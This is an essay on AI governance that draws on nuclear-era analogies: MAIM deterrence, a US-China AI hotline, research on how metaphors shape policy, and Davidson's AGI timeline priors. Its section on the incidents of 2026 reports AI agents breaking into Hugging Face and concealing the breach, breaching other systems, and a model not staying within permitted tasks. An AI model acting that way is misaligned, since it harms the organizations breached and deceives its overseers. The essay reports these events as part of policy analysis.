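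Countries still share an interest in keeping chips and dangerous models from terrorists. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", tries to make restrictions more attractive by offering something in return. According to Hatz, its members would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing the benefits widely, and coordinating limits on what non-members can buy. The second commitment resembles the access to civilian technology in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and is the only one of the three missing from current American policy toward China.

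### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

During the Cold War, each superpower could absorb a first strike and still destroy its attacker, so neither could gain by striking first. Strategists called this *mutual assured destruction*. Such deterrence did not require inspectors inside the other side's laboratories. In 1972 the two countries agreed to limit their defences against missiles, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to attack.

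Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that AI creates a similar standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate every other state.
2. A state that built one and lost control of it would also endanger every other state.
3. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, whichever outcome they expect.
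4. They have the means to stop it, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres.
5. No state can reliably protect a project of this size. Building the data centre underground could take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies could still get in.
6. Each state knows all this, so none makes an open bid for a monopoly.

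*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that states agree which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, keep chips away from terrorists and allow some inspection. It considers the standoff unlikely to last for decades.

Nuclear deterrence can prevent a missile launch by threatening retaliation afterwards, and a launch is unmistakable. MAIM instead requires states to recognize a dangerous AI project before it succeeds. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and a foreign intelligence agency would often have to decide whether to act on worse evidence.

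Cheap sabotage makes this uncertainty more dangerous. Let p be the chance that a rival's project would produce a superintelligence that harms the other state, L the size of that harm, and C the cost of attacking the project, including any retaliation. A state that simply weighs costs and benefits will attack when:

p × L > C, or p > C/L

In a nuclear first strike, C is about as large as L because the victim would destroy the attacker, so attacking makes sense only if disaster is otherwise nearly certain. If C for covert sabotage is a fiftieth of L, attacking makes sense when p is above 2%. Hendrycks and colleagues treat easy sabotage as a reason to expect states not to seek a monopoly. But easy sabotage would also give states a reason to attack projects that are probably harmless, including ordinary commercial ones.

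*Superintelligence Strategy* recognizes this danger and suggests inspections to distinguish destabilizing projects from everyday AI services. It also says that MAIM would stabilize relations without long treaty negotiations. These positions are hard to reconcile, because states would need to negotiate the inspections. MAIM might give states an incentive to accept verification, but they would still have to make verification possible.

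Historically, states have only sometimes attacked a rival's nuclear programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's enrichment plant around 2010 but did not end the programme. Sabotage may be even less effective against a finished AI model, because its owner can keep copies of the weights elsewhere.

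Throughout 2026, American companies announced how close they were to automating AI research, the kind of project MAIM should deter. China responded publicly by negotiating about AI risks rather than threatening data centres. Covert sabotage would leave little public trace, so this response is only modest evidence against the claim that MAIM is already in force.

Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has since described the danger more broadly. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he published an essay on 22 November saying it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. He urged researchers to leave the "default path".

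### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Policymakers already have examples of AI systems acting outside their limits. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the July test and tried to conceal the breach. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Anthropic also disclosed in July, according to Anadolu Agency, that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

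The companies responded partly by stopping some work. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for its newest models for two weeks. Anthropic said the same month that it had suspended some riskier training and outside tests of its models' hacking abilities for several weeks. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training its latest models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks.

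These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition leaves companies no choice. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Still, stopping for a few weeks to repair a product is much easier than giving up a lead. In February Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

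Nuclear testing shows how fragile voluntary pauses can be. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union abruptly resumed in September 1961. A pause in AI training would be harder to verify, because other countries could detect a large nuclear explosion, but nobody outside an AI company can easily tell whether it has stopped training a model.

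On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. An executive order of the same day requires federal agencies to use the term (*What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2026).

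The accord has since gained deadlines. Officials met the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on 3 December. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* says each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the January date.

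This still falls well short of how governments regulate nuclear power. A reactor's owner must show a regulator that the reactor is safe before switching it on. Wasil and colleagues, whose work on domestic regulation Hatz also reviews, want AI developers to meet the same rule by showing that certain risks are below a fixed limit. Other authors in her review recommend laws that make operators pay for accidents, as in the nuclear industry, and rules that specify in advance which events companies must report.

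Lawyers at Arnold & Porter note that voluntary commitments can over time shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that did not sign. That could give the accord some indirect legal weight. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the accord doesn't give any official the power to stop an unsafe model.

Domestic regulation is probably the easiest part of the nuclear model to apply to AI, because it doesn't require trust between rivals or a way to inspect foreign laboratories. Its main weakness is that AI developers, unlike reactor designers, have to rely on tests rather than calculations. A law could still require them to present their test results before release.

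### Does AI need a Hiroshima?

Several authors in Hatz's review argue that nuclear governance was helped by the destruction of Hiroshima, which convinced the world that nuclear weapons were dangerous, whereas countries still disagree about the risks of AI. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a collection of extracts for students, adds that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments try to control them. It says that radical proposals become feasible when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and when people sense a crisis in world affairs.

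Seeing what the bomb could do led governments to discuss the Baruch Plan, but they rejected it less than two years later. The bombing also encouraged the arms race. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin gave the Soviet bomb programme special powers and resources. A visible AI disaster could similarly frighten governments into cooperation or convince them that they must have the technology first.

The more lasting nuclear agreements came much later:

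| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1949 | First Soviet test; talks on the Baruch Plan collapse |
| 1957 | Countries found the IAEA |
| 1962 | Cuban missile crisis |
| 1963 | Moscow–Washington hotline; partial ban on nuclear tests |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1972 | First US–Soviet limits on missiles and missile defences |

By the 1960s both superpowers could destroy each other, and in the Cuban missile crisis they came close to a war that neither wanted. This fits Boudreaux and colleagues' view that agreement requires a shared sense of vulnerability. Hiroshima did not create one, since only the United States had the bomb. The equivalent for AI would be American and Chinese leaders each concluding that their own systems, not only the other side's, could harm them.

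The incidents of 2026 may have moved governments slightly in this direction. In the Hugging Face attack, an American company's agents attacked another company based in the United States, so a government could not blame it on a foreign enemy. But the damage was tiny compared with Hiroshima, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, expects governments to need a worse shock. He told VOA that deadly mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Liao also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and he wanted experts to develop them before a disaster.

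### A hotline for AI

The United States and China have begun with an arrangement closer to the 1963 hotline than to the Baruch Plan. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence". Both governments said the next exchange would take place in or by November.

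According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that the new agreement appears in none of the written statements released after the talks. Cold War nuclear treaties defined the weapons they limited, often in great detail, whereas nobody has publicly defined a major operation under the new agreement or said how much a person must do to count as involved. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds might meet the agreement's wording without exercising much control.

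An incident channel is a more modest and probably more achievable goal. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

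The nuclear hotline is an imperfect model for AI because a government may not know that a company's AI has caused an incident. A government normally learns very quickly if one of its own missiles is launched. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the company established only a week after the Hugging Face attack ended that its agents had probably carried it out. Triolo therefore thinks that both governments must first require their AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and then agree on when to notify each other. The White House accord is voluntary, so it does not let Washington require such reports.

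Bessent has also proposed that the United States and China share good practice in testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). Ding, who studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, found that sharing complex safety technology requires considerable trust, because each side risks revealing sensitive information. By Ding's reasoning, the two countries could fairly easily exchange a list of things to test for, but exchanging the results for their best models would be much harder because it would show each side what the other's AI could do.

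## How comparisons affect what people believe and what governments do

Officials who propose a hotline for AI may have got the idea from the Cold War, or they may have already wanted a channel to Beijing and used the famous precedent to win support for it. The comparison changed their decision only in the first case. Anyone who hopes to improve AI policy by correcting bad analogies needs to know which case is more common, because correcting an analogy changes very little when officials use it only to justify a decision they have already made. Most of the research on this question concerns wars and crime.

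### Fifty-five analogies and five stages

Matthijs Maas, who wrote the Institute for Law & AI's review of 55 analogies for AI, sorts them into five groups. Each analogy draws policymakers' attention to some problems and away from others:

| Group | Example | What it draws attention to |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Black box | Systems that nobody can explain or hold to account |
| How AI works | Autocomplete on steroids | Bias, mimicry and fundamental limits |
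| How people relate to AI | Animal | Who is liable for its behaviour, and whether it deserves protection |
| What people use AI for | Nuclear weapons | Races between states, and the spread of AI around the world |
| What side effects AI has | Pollutant | Damage to the reliability of online information |

Electricity is in the same group as nuclear weapons, but it draws attention to industry and inequality instead of rivalry between states. Cold fusion and time travel are not on the list. The entry closest to cold fusion is "trick", for people who expect unforeseen barriers to progress or think that hype distracts from social problems.

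Maas describes five stages at which a metaphor can make a difference:

1. Invention. In the early 1950s Soviet ideologues attacked cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, and philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines. Soviet scientists came to treat computers only as tools to think with, and their Academy of Sciences did not recognize the label "AI" until 1987.
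2. Research on a technology's effects. Comparing software code with legal text encouraged legal scholars to study what code does to people as well as how it works.
3. The political agenda. Vivid descriptions of injuries helped the campaigns to ban blinding lasers and landmines, but similar campaigning against "killer robots" has been less successful.
4. Policymaking. Officials who think of AI as a product tend to reach for product-safety law, which can miss dangers that arise during development.
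5. Laws and courts. Artists suing the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney called them collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's work. Defenders preferred to compare a generator to an art inspector who measures pictures without keeping them, which would make a copyright claim much weaker.

An analogy's influence is easiest to see in the courts, because judges often have to decide which earlier case a new one resembles and explain why. At the other stages it is harder to separate cause from effect. For example, Maas says that the American military's habit of calling the internet "cyberspace", a domain of war like land or sea, expanded its role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But generals who already wanted a larger role had reason to use the word. To find out which came first, a historian would need to know what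 officials said to each other before they decided.

### Korea, Munich and the war in Vietnam

Such records exist for the American decision to fight in Vietnam. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to study it. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, argues that leaders use analogies to think as well as to persuade. An analogy helps them to:

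- define what kind of situation they face
- judge how much is at stake
- find a possible response
- estimate whether that response will work
- decide whether it is morally right
- notice what could go wrong

At Munich in 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, but a world war still followed. American leaders concluded that giving way to an aggressor leads to a worse war later. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) quotes a private note in which President Lyndon Johnson applied this lesson to Vietnam: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand."

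Korea suggested a more specific policy. The United States sent troops there in 1950 and saved South Korea, but China entered the war as American forces advanced towards its border. Officials who compared Vietnam with Korea therefore had a reason to intervene and a reason to limit the intervention. In July 1965 Johnson set out five options for his advisers. The two comparisons bear on them roughly like this:

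| Option | What the comparisons suggested |
|---|---|
| Bomb North Vietnam with the full force of American air power | Could bring China into the war, as in Korea |
| Withdraw | Would repeat Munich |
| Keep forces at their existing level | Would probably lose South Vietnam slowly |
| Call up the reserves and put the country on a war footing | Could provoke China or the Soviet Union |
| Send the troops that commanders needed, as quietly as possible | Had saved South Korea, and seemed less likely to provoke China |

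Johnson chose the last.

Khong has several reasons for thinking the analogies did more than justify decisions already made. Officials used them in private, when they had no public to persuade, and kept using them when colleagues objected. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich. George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned of another Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. This persistence is weak evidence, because a president who had made up his mind for other reasons would have ignored Mansfield and Ball too.

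The better argument concerns the details of the policy. A general wish to stop communism explains why Johnson intervened in Vietnam, but it fits heavy bombing just as well as a quiet increase in troops. The comparison with Korea explains why he chose the limited option, but so does his fear that he would lose his social programmes in Congress if he put the country on a war footing. Still, a useful test of any claim that an analogy mattered is whether the analogy explains some feature of the policy that the ordinary motives don't.

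Analogies seem to have mattered much less in Congress. *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (Taylor and Rourke, 1995) examined how members used Munich and Vietnam in the 1991 debate over war with Iraq. Ideology and party determined most members' positions, and members mostly used the analogies to justify those positions afterwards.

This does not contradict Khong. Johnson had to choose among several ways of fighting, and he was partly working out his decision in writing. Members of Congress had to explain a vote in public, and most of them could take their position from their party. If the same is true of AI, a senator's speech comparing it with the bomb is weak evidence of why the senator votes for a bill, while an internal memorandum that uses the comparison to reject an option would be much stronger evidence of the reasons for a decision.

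### Crime as a beast or a virus

Psychologists can test influence more directly by changing the metaphor and keeping everything else the same. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph with statistics on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of those who read about a beast proposed more enforcement, such as catching and jailing criminals, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The others mostly proposed social reforms.

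The psychologists had asked other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. These people wanted to catch the beast and cage or kill it, and to find the source of the virus and stop it from spreading. The students seem to have applied these plans to crime, much as Gentner's theory of analogy would predict.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four more experiments to find out how the effect worked:

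- Changing the single word "beast" to "virus" in the first sentence was enough to change the answers.
- Thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a text without either word made no difference.
- A metaphor in the first sentence affected which further information people wanted to see.
- The same metaphor in the last sentence did not.

In every experiment that used a metaphor, people said the crime figures had influenced them and did not cite the metaphor. The results suggest that a metaphor works by organizing the facts that come after it. If so, the first comparison a person hears about AI could matter more than later ones, and people would be poor judges of how much it had affected them. In a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) found the effect also appeared when people chose from a list of policies.

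Other researchers failed to find the effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the original text had no neutral version for comparison and contained other metaphors, such as weakened "defense systems", that could have strengthened the first one. They added a version that called crime a "problem", and versions without the extra metaphors. In four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, the choice of metaphor made no difference. People became more favourable to enforcement after reading any version.

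The first three of these experiments could easily have missed a small effect. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967 people for an 80% chance of detecting one. They made the fourth experiment large enough, but still found no effect.

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) reported that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first experiments, but that metaphors still influenced people in new ones. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016) also found an effect. Metaphors can therefore probably change opinions about crime, but the effect depends on the wording and the audience, and the 18-point gap of 2011 is not a reliable estimate of its usual size.

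### Historical comparisons and opinion about AI

*Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports the experiments most similar to the use of history in AI policy. Across three studies, 4,444 Americans received scenarios in which a president chose a foreign policy. Agreement that he had chosen the best strategy was on average 7.4 percentage points higher when he justified his choice with a historical analogy than when he used no analogy.

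Blair and colleagues found that an analogy persuaded people better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice. This gives little support to the idea that historical analogies are especially persuasive. Someone who wants laws on AI could apparently persuade about as many people with a good argument that doesn't mention the atomic bomb. The result may not fully apply to AI, because the American public has heard presidents compare wars for generations but has much less experience with comparisons involving AI.

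Almost nobody seems to have tested whether comparing AI with the bomb or with electricity changes support for regulation. In *Narrative Frames*, Stone (2026) thinks metaphors are especially likely to influence the public on AI because the subject is technical and unfamiliar. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from experiments on other subjects, including the disputed ones on crime. Stone contributes a list of 49 types of metaphor, drawn from a database of 685 metaphors and from 82 earlier studies. Researchers could use the list to classify what politicians say about AI, but not to tell whether people believe it.

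In a 2025 study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from existing problems. But the headlines described risks directly, so the experiments did not measure the effect of comparing AI with something else.

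A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give three groups the same facts about AI, after first comparing it to the atomic bomb for one group, to electricity for another and to nothing for the third. They could then ask everyone whether the government should license large models. Given the dispute over crime metaphors, they would need the group that sees no comparison, and probably more than a thousand people in total.

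### A Manhattan Project for AI

In the first recommendation of its November 2024 annual report, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission defined AGI partly as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which most people would call superintelligence.

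A year later, on 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It is tempting to conclude that the commission's idea had become policy, but the two plans have little in common beyond the comparison:

| | Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
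| Goal | Reach AGI first | Use AI to speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and materials |
| Who does the work | Mainly AI, cloud and data-centre companies | The Department of Energy and its national laboratories, with outside partners |
| Main means | Multiyear government contracts and the highest defence priority for supplies | Government scientific data, supercomputers, AI agents and automated laboratories |

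The order names the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for investment in AI for science, so the plan's influence is documented. The order does not mention the commission.

The wording could easily have come from elsewhere. In July 2024, four months before the commission's report, The Washington Post reported that allies of Trump were drafting an order to launch "Manhattan Projects" for military technology. In April 2025, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan Project". One member of the commission, Jacob Helberg, later joined the State Department and could have carried the proposal into the government. But the order contains none of the proposal's distinctive parts, and more likely both documents used a phrase already popular in Washington.

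It is unclear whether the comparison shaped the Genesis Mission. The order describes the Manhattan Project as a basis for the Department of Energy and its laboratories, which gives the department a proud history and a natural claim to lead. But the department would have been an obvious choice anyway, because it owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers and a great deal of scientific data.

The order's design also owes little to the Manhattan Project. General Groves ran a secret military programme to build one weapon, whereas the order told the department to identify at least twenty scientific challenges and work on them with universities and companies. The comparison may have influenced the order, most likely by adding urgency, since the order demanded a first demonstration within 270 days. Even that is uncertain, because presidents often set short deadlines without mentioning the bomb.

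The commission's proposal depends more heavily on the comparison, which looks weak here. In 1942 only a government would pay for plants to separate uranium, because nobody could sell the product. AI companies have customers and already spend hundreds of billions of dollars. A government might still want to fund safety research or military uses that the market neglects, but the history of the bomb doesn't show that public money is needed to build more capable models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also objected that such a project would provoke the rivals it was supposed to beat.

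### Who benefits from each comparison

AI companies have an interest in comparing AI with the atomic bomb. If a technology could decide wars, governments will want to buy it, talented people will want to work on it, and investors will want to fund it. Altman told The New York Times in 2019 that OpenAI aspired to the Manhattan Project's level of ambition. The comparison also helps military agencies that want larger budgets and safety organizations that need donors to take the danger seriously.

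The Manhattan Project comparison carries a risk for the companies, though, because the government owned that project and controlled everything it produced. The commission's version removes most of this risk by paying companies through contracts. Companies have also become partners in the Genesis Mission, for which the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organizations in December 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

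Comparing AI to electricity suits firms that want to sell it to every industry without coming under any one industry's regulator. It also suits established companies whose managers want reassurance that they have decades to adapt.

Critics benefit when people think AI has little substance. A writer who compares it with cold fusion can attract readers who are tired of company announcements, and researchers who work on other methods have a better claim to funding if language models are a dead end. Officials can use the same comparison to avoid spending money on a problem that may never arise.

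Developers can also benefit when AI seems unimpressive. In a copyright case, a company is better off if its product is seen as only measuring pictures rather than as able to replace artists. Maas notes that social media firms preferred to be called "technology companies" and resisted the label "media companies", because the term can determine which laws apply. He also observes that calling AI a mirror of humanity may suggest that its biases come from society, which takes some of the blame off the people who chose the training data.

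A speaker's interest in a comparison doesn't make it wrong, but it can help listeners decide what to question. If a company compares its models to the atomic bomb when asking for government support, listeners can fairly ask whether it would accept the kind of licensing that applies to nuclear technology. They can also ask a critic who calls the same models a trick what result would change his mind.

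## Counting many past technologies instead of choosing one

Counting many past projects, instead of accepting the one a speaker chooses, can limit the influence of speakers with something to gain. People cite the atomic bomb knowing that it succeeded, so we learn almost nothing from it about how often ambitious research projects succeed. We would learn much more from a project drawn at random from a list of all such projects, because it would be nine times as likely to have succeeded with a 90% success rate as with a 10% rate.

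A single case is also a poor guide to how long a project will take. The first bomb exploded six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) lists 11 research efforts that succeeded, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Someone who judged by the bomb alone would expect a typical project on that list to take about a tenth of the time it took.

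Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy is a worked example of using reference classes to forecast AGI. Davidson asks what someone could reasonably believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began at a workshop at Dartmouth College. Each year they learn how many people work on AI, how much computing power those people use, and whether anyone has built AGI yet. They hear nothing about what AI systems can do or what experts expect. The result is a *prior*, a probability that someone holds before considering a particular body of evidence, which they can then adjust for everything they missed.

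### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. His *rule of succession* gives the chance that the next trial succeeds:

(past successes + 1) / (past trials + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession works as if we had already seen one success and one failure before we started counting. After three sunrises in three days, it gives a 4/5 chance of a fourth, which seems more sensible than certainty.

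For AGI, each year of research counts as a trial. By 2020 researchers had failed for 64 years, so the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the 16 years to the end of 2036.

Under this rule, the scientists at Dartmouth in 1956, with no past trials to count, should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research almost never succeeds that quickly, and anyone could have known this in 1956. The answer also depends on the unit of time. The chance of success within ten years rises to 99% if each month counts as a trial, and falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years. Because the rule starts out far too optimistic, its 20% estimate after 64 failures is also too high.

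### A more realistic starting point

Davidson keeps Laplace's basic idea but lets the forecaster choose the starting point. The chance of success next year becomes:

1 / (N + n/v)

- N sets the *first-trial probability*, 1/N, which is the chance that the first year of serious research succeeds.
- n is the number of years that have failed so far.
- v is the number of *virtual successes*, the imaginary successes seen before counting began. It controls how strongly failures lower the estimate.

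Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, illustrates v with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, the yearly chance falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. A large v suits someone who is already confident about how hard the problem is. Davidson favours values between 0.5 and 1 because he thinks nobody has grounds for such confidence about AGI.

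His preferred first-trial probability is 1/300. With v = 1, the calculation for 2020 to 2036 goes like this:

1. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + 64) = 1/364.
2. The chance that this year fails is 363/364. If it does, the chance that the following year fails is 364/365, and so on.
3. The chance that all 16 years fail is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 363/379.
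4. The chance of AGI in that period is therefore 16/379, or about 4.2%.

The same cancelling gives a short formula for any period of m years when v = 1:

m / (N + n + m − 1)

By the end of 2026, researchers will have failed for 70 years. The chance of success in the following ten years is then 10/379, or about 2.6%. This is lower than 4.2% almost entirely because the period is ten years instead of 16. Over 16 years, the chance would still be about 4.2%.

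The choice of N matters far more than a few extra years of failure:

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first 100 years | Chance in 16 years after 64 failures | Chance in 10 years after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The table weakens the common argument that AGI must still be far away because people have tried for seventy years and failed. Those failures should greatly lower the estimate of someone who expected quick success. But someone who began with a first-trial probability of 1/1000 expected them, so their yearly chance falls only from 1/1000 to 1/1070. Sceptics who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below 1% therefore can't justify that figure from the record of failure alone. They need good reasons to think that AGI was always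 likely to take many centuries, or direct evidence that today's researchers are nowhere near it.

### Four reference classes

Davidson looks for a first-trial probability in four groups of past or present projects:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Relevance to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Highest |
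| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Weak in practice |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Moderate |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Lowest |

The first class gives three figures because it is hard to say how well AI compares with other fields. Researchers in physics, medicine, transport and communication have achieved many of their major goals. Davidson therefore thinks that a serious field deserves at least a 3% chance of reaching a central goal within a century, which corresponds to roughly 1/3000. A 25% chance within a century corresponds to 1/300, and a 50% chance within fifty years corresponds to 1/50.

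The second class is a check on excessive optimism. Suppose researchers in 2020 were trying to build ten technologies that could each transform society. If each had a high chance of arriving in any given year, we should expect several within a decade, which seems unrealistic. Davidson expects fewer than 0.5 of them on average, from which he derives the limit of 1/100. Expecting fewer than 0.25 gives the stricter limit. He puts little trust in either figure because it's hard to say which technologies belong on the list.

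For the third class, he assumes that two developments in history have changed work and society as much as AGI might, and that such developments are more likely in years when technology advances faster. These assumptions give a yearly chance of about 1/130 for another such development. AGI is only one of the things that could come next, so its chance should be lower. But two cases are very few to estimate a rate from, and some people would say nothing in history compares with AGI.

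Mathematics has the best data. AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. But proving a theorem has little in common with building a machine that can do nearly every kind of mental work. Conjectures will also become harder to use as a comparison, because AI models now help to prove them, so a higher rate of proofs would partly reflect progress in AI.

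Davidson combines the four by judgment rather than with a formula. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single guess, and says that others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. A factor of three in either direction would change his 4.2% to about 1.6% or 8.9%. (Epoch AI mistakenly gives 4% as his first-trial probability. That is his result for 2036; a first-trial probability of 4% would make the result about 15%.)

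### Counting researchers and computing power

Davidson also tries a version that measures trials by research effort instead of calendar years, because a year in which a hundred thousand people work on AI seems more likely to produce AGI than one in which a few dozen do. In this version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI.

He estimates that this total grows by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. On that basis, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year of research in a typical field. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. Putting these into the short formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or about 8%. The answer doubles instead of rising two and a half times because faster growth adds past failures as well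 as future chances.

In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. This gives a chance of about 15%, but the result depends heavily on how much companies will spend. If the most expensive training run before the end of 2036 costs $100 million, the chance is 11%, and if it costs $100 billion, the chance is 20%. Davidson considered $100 million conservative, and Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that to train, so someone using this version today should lean towards the higher result. However, this version relies partly on guesses about how much computation a brain performs, so it ignores the details of AI less strictly than the other two do.

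For his overall estimate, Davidson gives each of the three versions a starting weight of 30% and leaves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. This puts the probability of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, and he considers anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if 2025 passed without AGI.

### If AGI might be impossible

The basic formula assumes that researchers will succeed eventually if they keep trying. Someone who doubts this, despite the evidence from the human brain, can give some initial weight to impossibility and increase it after each failure. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and an initial weight of 20%, the calculation is:

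1. If AGI is impossible, the chance of 64 failures is 100%.
2. If it is possible, the chance of 64 failures is 99/163, or about 61%.
3. The new weight on impossibility is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.61), or about 29%.

The chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 then falls from 8.9% to 6.3%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the weight on AGI being impossible rises only to 23%, because a long run of failures is less surprising when success seemed unlikely from the start.

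Great initial optimism can therefore lead to a lower estimate later. Someone who started with a 1 in 10 chance of AGI in the first year, and a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, should by 2020 have thought it 67% likely to be impossible. Their estimate for 2036 would be 5.9%, lower than that of the more cautious person who started at 1 in 100.

### Which projects belong in the count?

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between reference classes the *reference class problem*. Reviewers of Davidson's report proposed several other classes, including hard business problems and very difficult ancient ambitions (immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the Moon). Of these ambitions, only flying to the Moon has clearly been achieved, so this class makes AGI look much less likely.

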